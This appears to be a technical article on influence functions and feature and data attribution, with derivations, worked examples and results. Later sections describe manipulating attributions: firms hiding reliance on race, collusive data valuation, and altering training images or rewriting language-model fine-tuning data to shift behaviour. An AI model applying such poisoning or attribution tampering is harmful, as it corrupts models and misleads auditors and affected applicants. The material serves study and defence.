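# Influence functions, and the manipulation of feature and data attributions

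## Attributing a prediction to input features or to training examples

An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. In machine learning, it is a form of data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training data. Feature attribution instead traces the output to parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. Both produce scores. People may use these scores to check a model for discrimination or to decide how much a data supplier should earn, and some of them have a reason to tamper with the scores.

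Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model rated the applicant's risk of default too high. The applicant might ask which entries in her application, such as her income, debts or postcode, counted against her. She might also ask which past borrowers in the bank's records led the model to rate an application like hers so badly. An answer to one question doesn't answer the other. For example, her postcode may account for most of the score, possibly because of forty old defaults on a single street. Koh and Liang (2017) made a similar distinction in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Earlier work explained how a fixed model arrived at a prediction, and they wanted to explain where the model had come from.

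### Loss, parameters and gradients

A training example is a pair z = (x, y). Here x holds the entries of a past application and y records whether the borrower repaid. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A simple scoring formula has one parameter per entry plus a constant, while a large neural network can have billions.

The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. The training loss is the average over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and training means searching for the parameters that minimize it.

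A gradient is a list of slopes. Gradient-based data attribution uses slopes with respect to the parameters. For example, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. Gradient-based feature attribution holds the parameters fixed and uses slopes with respect to the input, such as the rate at which the risk score would change with each entry on the form.

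*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds of attribution into one notation. For an input x, feature attribution gives a score φᵢ(x) to each feature i, and data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example j. The applicant would get perhaps twenty feature scores and, if the bank has kept many years of records, several hundred thousand data scores. The two fields developed separately, but Zhang and colleagues argue that they share the same techniques: removing a feature or training example and observing how the output changes, using gradients, or fitting a simple linear model to a complicated one.

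### Scoring the features of an input

Gradient saliency is the simplest of the feature methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of an image classifier's class score with respect to each pixel and uses its size as the pixel's importance. The network behaves roughly like a linear function close to the given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. One backward pass computes the derivatives for every pixel.

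The gradient at a single point can mislead, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a toy example of a function with one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only feature.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (for images, a black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

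IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the toy case with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and a loan form has no obvious equivalent of a black picture, since an applicant with no income and no debts is not neutral. Several sets of axioms single out the straight-line method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

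LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made many altered copies of an input by switching off parts of it, recorded the model's output on each, and fitted a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores.

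SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a participant's average marginal contribution to a joint enterprise over all orders in which the participants could join. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as the participants. In an invented example, the model gives an average risk of 10 per cent, our applicant gets 30, and only her debts and her postcode matter. Revealing the debts first raises the risk to 14, and adding the postcode raises it to 30. Revealing the postcode first raises it to 18, and adding the debts raises it to 30. The debts therefore add 4 points in one order and 12 in the other, which averages to 8, and the postcode gets the remaining 12. With many features the number of combinations becomes very large, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the values by sampling or with a weighted regression that closely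 resembles LIME.

These methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly. Consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked through this example, thought the preference for one result over the other was somewhat subjective.

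### Scoring the training examples

To measure what one past borrower contributed to a prediction, we can delete that borrower's record, retrain the model and compare the outputs. The change in the output is called the leave-one-out effect, and many other data attribution methods try to approximate it. Scoring every example this way requires retraining the model once per example. *Concept Influence* (2026) says that leave-one-out and Shapley calculations require a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

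Influence functions avoid the retraining by using only the finished model to estimate the effect of a small change in one training example's weight. The estimate uses gradients of the loss and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The result for one training example and one test point (or a whole test set) is called an influence score.

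TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, representing each example by a gradient. It reduces the dimension of those gradients with a random matrix that roughly preserves their inner products, then applies a long-established leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression. It steadies the scores by averaging over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Datamodels, a rival approach, fits its scores to the results of retraining on random subsets, which may take tens of thousands of models or more. Park and colleagues report that TRAK achieves comparable accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

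The Shapley value can also assign credit to training examples. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines an example's worth as the performance it adds, averaged over the possible subsets of the other examples. Suppose two credit bureaus sell the bank identical records. Leave-one-out may give each bureau almost no credit, since the other's copy remains, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the value by adding examples one at a time in random orders, stopping each run once further additions hardly changed performance.

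Their purpose was data valuation, which assigns a worth or a payment to training examples, or to their suppliers, according to how much they contribute. In one experiment they valued the patient records of 22 British health centres for disease prediction, and one centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspected that its patients differed from the general population, in that age did not separate the sick from the healthy as it did elsewhere.

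They also stated that no record has a universal value, because its value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data. This is a reasonable definition, but it means that a payment depends on choices made by people other than the supplier.

### Estimation error and manipulation

Attribution scores can be wrong for two separate reasons, estimation error and manipulation. Estimation error is the gap between a score and the quantity it should estimate, and it occurs without an adversary. Manipulation is a deliberate change to an input, a model or training data that produces a desired attribution while the model appears to behave normally.

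Estimation error is common. LIME, for example, fits its explanations to random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this process involves several sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even near the input.

Randomness in training complicates data attribution. Two runs on the same records with different random seeds can produce noticeably different models, and, as Park and colleagues note, the data cannot explain that difference. The leave-one-out effect therefore also varies between runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) examines how sensitive this effect and the methods that approximate it are to noise.

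Disagreement between attribution methods does not necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods for attributing predictions to training examples, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Scores agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or word overlap, but agreement was low between methods that used different kinds. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the different kinds of methods capture distinct notions of influence. If so, some of the disagreement is not error.

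An auditor cannot treat an odd score as proof of tampering, because attribution methods can produce odd scores without tampering, and a tamperer can always blame noise. Using more samples or training more models will reduce random error, but it does little against a model deliberately built to give wrong scores.

### What an adversary can alter

There are three things to alter: the input under explanation, the model, and the training data.

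An adversary can also manipulate an attribution by altering only the input, without touching the model or its training. The adversary looks for a small alteration, ideally one that nobody would notice, that changes the attribution but keeps the prediction the same. A photograph, with thousands of pixels to adjust, leaves far more room for this than a loan application, where the stated income has to be true.

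A firm can change its model to hide which features drive its decisions. Suppose the bank's model relies on race, or on a postcode that stands in for race, and a regulator asks for feature attributions. The bank then has a motive to build a model that makes the same decisions but whose attributions point to income and debts. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) write in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that corrupting the training process was the popular choice in attacks on feature attributions, because nobody can detect it without access to the training pipeline or its logs.

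The same paper applies the idea to data valuation. Vendors supply a fixed set of data, and one party both trains the model and computes the influence scores that set the payments. That party can collude with a vendor by training a different model, close to the honestly trained one in test accuracy, that moves the vendor's examples into the top-k, the k highest-ranked. The party manipulates the model rather than just the reported scores because, Yadav and colleagues argue, an auditor who can submit test samples would easily catch crudely forged scores. They also consider an adversary who isn't seeking payment but wants to corrupt scores that someone else will use to make a later model fairer.

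A data seller acting alone can alter only the data it offers, not the model or the attribution scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who buys data at regular intervals and pays a fixed sum for each of the k training examples that score highest for each validation case, a case set aside for checking the model. With k = 10 and 1,000 validation cases, there are 10,000 paid places, and a seller whose examples fill 300 of them collects 3 per cent of the money. The seller wants to fill more places without supplying more data, and may make only small changes to real data because large ones would be easy to spot. The developer pays only for the top k because the scores of minor contributors are unreliable, but this rule also sets the threshold that a dishonest seller's examples must reach.

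## How an influence function is derived and computed

### From robust statistics to machine learning

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few unusual or faulty observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator such as the mean as a function of the whole distribution of the data and essentially took its first derivative. Moving a small share t of the probability onto a value x shifts the estimate. The influence curve at x is the limit of that shift divided by t as t goes to zero.

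For the mean, the influence curve is x minus the mean. This has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can move the mean any distance. The median is much harder to move, since a value of one million affects it no more than a value just above the median.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to know which observations in an actual data set had done most to determine a fitted regression. He measured how far the estimated coefficients move when the analyst deletes one observation, relative to the uncertainty in those coefficients. This seems to require a fresh regression for every deletion, but Cook showed that the original fit is enough, because the distance for observation i equals

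Dᵢ = (tᵢ² / p) × vᵢ / (1 − vᵢ)

Here p is the number of coefficients, and tᵢ is the residual (the gap between the observed and fitted values) divided by its standard error. The leverage vᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the observation's inputs are unusual. An observation that the regression fits badly may therefore have less influence than one that it fits better but whose inputs are unusual.

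Cook tried the measure on employment figures for 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables as inputs. 1956 had the largest standardized residual, but its distance was only 0.23. The largest distance was 0.61, for 1951, although neither its residual nor its leverage was the largest. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

*Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) covers both deleting an observation and slightly changing its weight. Koh and Liang later brought its result for a small extra weight to machine learning. Cook had doubts about the connection to Hampel's influence curve. The curve relies on the true distribution behind the data, and Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" to an analyst reweighting the cases at hand. The machine-learning version avoids this difficulty because it differentiates the loss on the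 actual training set, but it has to work at a much larger scale. An experiment that Cook and Weisberg published in 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters, whereas Koh and Liang's first test had 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters.

### The derivation

Let the training loss be R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize it. The gradient of R with respect to the parameters, ∇R, is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

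Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters, θ̂(ε), minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so ε = 1/n counts z twice and ε = −1/n removes it. The slope of the new loss is zero at the new minimum:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This is the first-order condition. It holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side is constant and its derivative with respect to ε must also be zero. The chain rule and the product rule give

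∇²R(θ̂(ε)) · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂(ε)) · dθ̂/dε = 0

At ε = 0 the last term vanishes and θ̂(ε) becomes θ̂. The matrix ∇²R(θ̂) is the Hessian, H. What remains is H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence of z on the parameters. The gradient of the loss on z gives the direction in which z alone would move the parameters, and the inverse Hessian adjusts that movement for the curvature of the training loss. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other examples. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient can change the parameters a lot.

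One more use of the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss at a test point:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This number is the influence score. The score for a test set is the sum of the scores for its members. A similar derivation gives the effect of changing the features of z instead of its weight.

The derivation relies on three assumptions. The parameters must be at the minimum, because otherwise ∇R(θ̂) is not zero and the first-order condition fails even before any weight changes. The loss must be twice differentiable, because differentiating the first-order condition produces second derivatives. Finally, the training loss must be strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and H must be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction at that point. H then has an inverse, and the minimum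 moves smoothly as ε changes. Strict convexity alone is not enough, because a function such as θ⁴ is strictly convex but has zero curvature at its minimum, so H has no inverse there.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) obtains the same derivative using Hampel's approach, which shifts a share of the weight from the whole training set onto z instead of adding weight to z. The two approaches agree because taking weight evenly from every example does not move the minimum. The paper also assumes bounded gradients and third derivatives, to guarantee limits on how much a score can change when the data change.

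### What the sign means

With this sign convention, a positive score means that more weight on z would raise the test loss, so z is harmful for that test point and removing it should help. A negative score means that z is helpful. Multiplying the score by −1/n gives the predicted change in test loss from removing z.

Other papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks a training example that supports the prediction, so removing it should lower the model's confidence. That paper also standardizes the scores across the training set, so their sizes can't be compared with those from the formula above. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the effect of dropping an example, so its formula has no minus sign.

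The sign matters when money depends on the ranking. Yadav and colleagues print the formula with Koh and Liang's minus sign, but in their data valuation setting the example with the highest score earns the most. A buyer who followed this literally would pay the most for the example that most increases the test loss. To reward helpful data, the buyer has to reverse the sign first.

### A worked example

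Suppose we want to estimate a mean from four numbers: 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss for a number z is (θ − z)²/2, and the average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for z is θ − z and the second derivative is 1, so H = 1.

The gradient for the training example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. For a test point at 1, the gradient is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a score of −(3 × 1 × −6) = 18. The 10 is harmful because it pulls the estimate away from 1. Removing it should change the test loss by −18/4 = −4.5.

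The actual change is easy to check. Without the 10 the mean is 2, and the loss at 1 falls from (4 − 1)²/2 = 4.5 to (2 − 1)²/2 = 0.5, a change of −4.0. The same calculation for every training example gives:

| Training example | Score for test point 1 | Predicted change in loss on removal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | −6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | −3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
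| 10 | +18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The scores add up to zero here, as they always do, because the training gradients sum to zero at the minimum. If one training example has a helpful score for a test point, at least one other must have a harmful score, however good the data are. An influence score is therefore a poor measure of a training example's absolute worth.

For a test point at 3, the prediction is badly wrong. The test gradient is 1, the training point at 10 has a score of 6, and the predicted change in test loss from removing that point is −1.5. The actual change is zero, because the estimate moves from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3.

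Two approximations cause these gaps. One is in the predicted change to the parameter. The influence function predicts that θ will fall by 6/4 = 1.5, to 2.5, but θ actually falls by 2. The formula uses the curvature of the loss on all four examples, whereas deleting an example removes its share of the curvature as well as its gradient. Three quarters of the curvature remains, so the true change is 1.5 / 0.75 = 2.

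The formula's other approximation is to treat the test loss as a straight line. At θ = 4 the loss for test point 1 has a slope of 3, so along the straight line, lowering θ by 2 would change the loss by −6. The real loss curve flattens as θ approaches 1, which adds 2²/2 = 2, so the actual change is −4. For test point 3 the slope is only 1, so the straight line gives a change of −2. The curvature again adds 2, so the loss does not change.

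For test point 1, the two errors partly offset each other, so correcting only the error in the parameter would make the predicted change in loss less accurate, moving it from −4.5 to −6. When we remove the 1, the 2 or the 3, the estimate moves away from the test point, and both errors make the prediction too small.

Both errors shrink quickly as the data set grows. If the training set contained each of the four numbers a thousand times, the mean would still be 4, but removing a single 10 would hardly move it. The predicted change for test point 3 would be −0.0015, and the actual change would be within 0.1 per cent of that.

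### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has an influence score in closed form. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the model assign the label y a probability of σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)) and its gradient is −σ(−yθᵀx)yx. The Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ σ(θᵀxᵢ)σ(−θᵀxᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

Substituting these into the general formula gives

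I(z, z_test) = −y_test · y · σ(−y_testθᵀx_test) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x_testᵀH⁻¹x

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. Suppose the bank's model gave one past borrower a 10 per cent chance of default and another a 95 per cent chance, and both defaulted. The factor is 0.9 for the surprising default and 0.05 for the expected one, so the surprising default has 18 times as much influence, all else being equal. The test point has a corresponding factor, so if the model already predicts its label correctly with near certainty, all training examples have small influence scores for that prediction.

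The last part, x_testᵀH⁻¹x, measures the similarity between the training example and the test point, and the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Koh and Liang show the effect of this weighting with a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the ordinary dot product of two images is never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore looks helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 looks harmful, but including it shows that many of the training 7s are harmful too. When Koh and Liang instead left out the training example's error factor, they overestimated the influence of many examples that the model already fitted well.

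A helpful training example can also have the opposite label from the test example. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of Inception, an image-recognition network, to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. Some of the most helpful images for recognizing a particular fish were pictures of dogs, which a search for the most similar-looking training images would have missed.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

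The inverse Hessian in the formula takes a lot of memory and computation. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. At one million parameters, that is a trillion entries, or about four terabytes in single precision. With n training examples, forming the matrix takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more.

We never need the inverse itself, though. We need its product with a gradient, and for a given test point the same product serves every training example. Koh and Liang first compute

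s_test = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂)

and then obtain each score as −s_test · ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂). The expensive step happens once per test point, and each training example afterwards costs one gradient and one dot product.

To find s_test without forming or storing H, they use Hessian-vector products. For any vector v, Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Software that computes gradients automatically can also compute this rate. With a method that Pearlmutter published in 1994, the work for a single training example is of the same order as computing its gradient.

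Conjugate gradients is an established way to compute H⁻¹v, where v is the test gradient, from products with H. It minimizes the function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, whose gradient, Ht − v, is zero exactly when t = H⁻¹v. Each step needs one product Ht. An exact answer takes p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that each step goes through the entire training set.

LiSSA, short for Linear (time) Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, uses one training example per step. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan introduced it in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) as a way to train models, with the gradient of the training loss in the role of v. Koh and Liang put the test gradient there instead. The method starts from a power series:

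H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + (I − H)³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. The series converges if the curvature in every direction lies between 0 and 1, which can require scaling the loss down first. With a single parameter and H = 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. A recursion adds up the series term by term:

next estimate = v + (I − H) × previous estimate

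With v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. LiSSA replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example. This Hessian equals H on average, so the estimate is right on average, but any single run is noisy. The usual remedy is to average the results of r runs of t steps each.

The whole computation for one test point takes on the order of np + rtp operations. Ignoring constant factors, this is less than a billion operations for Koh and Liang's 55,000 examples and 7,840 parameters, with r = 10 and t = 5,000. Forming and inverting the Hessian would take about four trillion.

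The recursion converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, each step removes one per cent of the remaining error, so it takes about 460 steps to bring the error down to one per cent of its starting value. The inverse Hessian is largest in these flat directions, so stopping early shrinks some of the biggest contributions to the score. The user also has to choose the scaling, the number of steps and the number of repeats, which the formula does not specify. Very large networks need rougher approximations to the Hessian.

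### Comparisons with retraining

The most direct way to test an influence score is to compare its prediction with the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang did this with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They chose a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, and removed each in turn. When they computed the scores with conjugate gradients, the predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes. LiSSA was also accurate with 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, which together use fewer draws than there are training examples. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images.

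These conditions suited the method because the loss is smooth and convex, the model had been trained to the minimum, and there were about seven training examples per parameter. The comparison also used the 500 largest scores, which are the easiest to get right, and it gives little information about the order of the other 54,500 images.

Koh and Liang then tested the method on a model that violated its assumptions. They trained a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, on a tenth of the MNIST training data. After 500,000 steps it still hadn't converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning the loss did not curve upward in every direction. To compensate, they used damping, which adds a constant (here 0.01) to the curvature in every direction. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

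The scores can remain meaningful even when training has not converged. Away from the minimum, the training loss still has a slope, and an optimizer would move the parameters down it whichever example we reweighted. To a first approximation, this movement is the same for every example, and the influence function captures the part of the parameter change that depends on the example. But this argument requires the parameters to be near a minimum.

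The way Koh and Liang retrained the network also made this experiment a mild test. After removing each image, they continued from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which kept the network near the solution that the influence function describes. Retraining from random parameters could have led to a different solution. The predicted changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but they could still have been consistently too large or too small.

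Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a non-differentiable loss using a support vector machine, a classifier whose usual loss, max(0, 1 − s), has a kink at s = 1, where s measures how confidently the model is right. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the calculation doesn't account for how close an example is to it, and the influence scores were much too large. They then kept the trained model and replaced the loss with a smooth curve only when computing the scores. The correlation between the scores and the real effect of retraining was then 0.95 for a very close approximation to the kink and 0.91 for a looser one.

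Convexity and smoothness don't guarantee accuracy. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that even in logistic regression, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removal when the number of parameters is close to or exceeds the number of training examples. As in the worked example, the estimate ignores the curvature lost when a training example is removed. There, with one parameter, each of the four numbers supplied a quarter of the curvature, but in a model with as many parameters as training examples, a single one may supply most of the curvature in some direction.

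A better approximation recomputes the Hessian without the deleted example and takes one Newton step, which is a jump to the minimum of the parabola that best fits the remaining loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that Pregibon had observed the accuracy of this step for logistic regression in 1981. It would normally require a new inversion for every deletion, but in logistic regression it is enough to divide the influence on the parameters by 1 − h, where h is a form of leverage:

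h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) · xᵀH⁻¹x / n

ŷ is the model's predicted probability for the example. In the estimate of the mean, h was ¼, and multiplying by the correction of 4/3 turns the predicted movement of 1.5 into the true movement of 2. For an example with h = 0.5, the ordinary influence function predicts half of the Newton step.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five data sets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples at a time and refitted the model after each removal. The corrected predictions were close to the real effects, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On a set of film reviews, the two versions gave similar predictions when examples far outnumbered parameters, but the ordinary version got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins discarded data. A strong regularization penalty, which keeps the parameters small, also made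 the predictions more similar, because it adds curvature that remains when examples are deleted.

### Finding mislabelled examples

An influence score doesn't need a separate test point. The self-influence of a training example, I(z, z), approximates how the loss on that example would change if the model trained without it. In logistic regression it equals

I(z, z) = −σ(−yθᵀx)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

A training example's influence on its own loss is never positive, since giving the example more weight can only reduce that loss. The size of this influence is a squared measure of how badly the model fits the example, multiplied by a measure of how unusual the example's inputs are. Cook's distance has much the same structure.

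Koh and Liang used self-influence to search for wrong labels in 4,147 training emails marked as spam or not spam. They flipped a random 10 per cent of the labels, trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, and ranked the emails by the size of their self-influence. They then simulated a person checking the emails in that order and correcting each wrong label. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, ranking by self-influence found the errors and restored the model's accuracy with fewer checks than ranking by training loss or checking at random.

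Self-influence probably has an advantage over training loss because of the emails with unusual words. Few other emails contain those words, so the model can fit a wrong label on such an email without losing accuracy elsewhere. The loss on the mislabelled email then falls, and a ranking by loss may miss it, but its self-influence stays high because its inputs are still unusual.

More recently, Li and colleagues reported results for a version of self-influence that is itself a leverage score, computed from the model's features for each example. A mislabelled example outranked a correctly labelled one in 97 per cent of random pairings, and the top 20 per cent of the ranking contained 94.1 per cent of the wrong labels. Koh and Liang, however, flipped labels at random. Someone who chose which labels to corrupt could favour emails with common words and an ambiguous message, which the model would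 fit fairly well under either label.

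## Attributing influence to the features of a training example

An influence score measures the effect of a training example as a whole. If an old default in the bank's records raised our applicant's risk score, that borrower's postcode may have mattered more than his debts, but the influence score cannot separate the two. We can separate them with the same calculus by changing one feature of the example instead of its weight and calculating how the test loss changes.

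### From weights to features

Suppose we replace the training example z = (x, y) with a slightly altered version, z_δ = (x + δ, y). Koh and Liang treat this as moving a small weight ε from z to z_δ. Each version affects the parameters through its own gradient, with opposite signs:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹(∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂))

A full replacement moves the example's whole weight, so ε = 1/n. When δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is roughly ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) · δ. The matrix ∇ₓ∇L is a mixed derivative, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as one feature of z changes. Multiplying by the test gradient gives

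change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) · δ

Without the factor 1/n, the expression in front of δ is the perturbation influence of z. It contains one number for each feature.

Computing perturbation influence takes little more computation than an ordinary influence score. Once we have s_test = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), the product s_test · ∇L(z, θ̂) is a single number, the influence score with its sign reversed. Differentiating that number with respect to x gives the values for all the features at once. Perturbation influence is therefore gradient saliency applied to an influence score instead of a class score.

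In the earlier example, the estimate was the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each training example has one feature, the number itself. The gradient of its loss is θ − z, so the mixed derivative is −1. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for test point 1 is 3, so the perturbation influence is −(3 × 1 × −1) = 3. We divide this by n = 4 to estimate that moving one training value by d changes the test loss by about 0.75d. The exact change is 0.75d + d²/32, or 0.78 for d = 1.

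The result is the same for all four training values, although their influence scores for this test point range from −9 to +18. Removing the 10 would help a lot, but raising it to 11 does exactly as much harm as raising the 3 to 4.

Koh and Liang used perturbation influence to find the cause of an error they had planted. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned, but they deleted 20 of the 21 who hadn't, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. This cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the child indicator. For one misclassified child, however, the four children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other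 training example, and perturbation influence showed that the child indicator contributed substantially to their influence.

### Flipping predictions by altering training images

Anyone who can calculate how a training feature affects a prediction can also change the feature to make the prediction worse. Koh and Liang tried this on their Inception classifier, which correctly labelled 591 of 600 test images of dogs and fish. For each of the 591, they chose a training image and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that would raise the loss on that test image. They then retrained the top layer, recalculated the directions and repeated the process up to 100 times.

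Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 test images separately, starting each time with a fresh copy of the training set. Altering one training image per attack flipped the prediction for 335 test images, or 57 per cent. Altering two flipped 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also targeted 30 photographs of the same dog together, and altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

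The changes were invisible because Koh and Liang required each altered image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes, so a real attacker would need some way to supply unrounded values. Measured in pixels, an image moved by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Measured in the network's final features, it moved by about the full average distance, so a defender might detect the attack there. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

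The attack changes predictions without controlling the attribution scores. Later attacks target the scores directly, which requires a different objective.

Newer work on language models has used influence scores to choose which examples to alter, but with much larger alterations. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these scores to select 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, then replaced the answers with ones that either declined or attempted to answer the question. In four models, this shifted the tendency to decline unanswerable questions in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting an answer is far too large a change for the small-δ formula to apply, and Luo and colleagues don't present their result as a test of it. They also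 report that Infusion, an earlier attack that makes influence-guided changes to training examples, worked reliably only on image models.

### Training-feature attribution

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to finding artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training set but have nothing to do with the real task. Its method, training-feature attribution, ranks the training examples for a given prediction and then scores the words within the top and bottom examples. One version scores words by the gradient of the influence score with respect to them, as in Koh and Liang's formula. Others rank the examples by how similar the model's representations of them are to its representation of the input, or use integrated gradients to score the words.

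They tested the methods on two known artifacts, using classifiers built on the language model BERT. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which allows a model to predict the sentiment from the rating alone. For these reviews, a method succeeded if a number from 1 to 10 appeared among its top five words. The other task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the models tended to predict yes whenever the sentences shared words. A method succeeded on this task if its top word appeared in both sentences of the training pair.

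| Method | Rating found (%) | Shared word found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on the test input only | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test input only | 78.0 | – |
| Similarity + gradients | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |

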